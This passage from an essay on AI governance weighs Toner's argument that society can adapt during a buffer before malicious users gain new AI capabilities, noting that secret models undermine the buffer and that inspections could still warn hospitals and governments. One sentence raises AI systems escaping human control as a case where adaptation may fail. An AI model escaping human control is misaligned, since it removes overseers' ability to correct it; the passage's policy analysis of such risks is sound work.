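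They are less convincing as a substitute for detecting a covert success. Toner defines the buffer as a period when "we know" what malicious users will soon be able to do. If a model were secret, we would not know, and the period could pass before anyone began to prepare. Toner also limits her argument to misuse. She is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control, and concedes it may fail if progress is very fast. Protecting hospitals and power grids would also do little against a state that had gained a decisive military advantage.

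Inspectors who discovered a covert model a year late probably could not stop it from spreading, but they could still tell hospitals, software companies and other governments what to prepare for.
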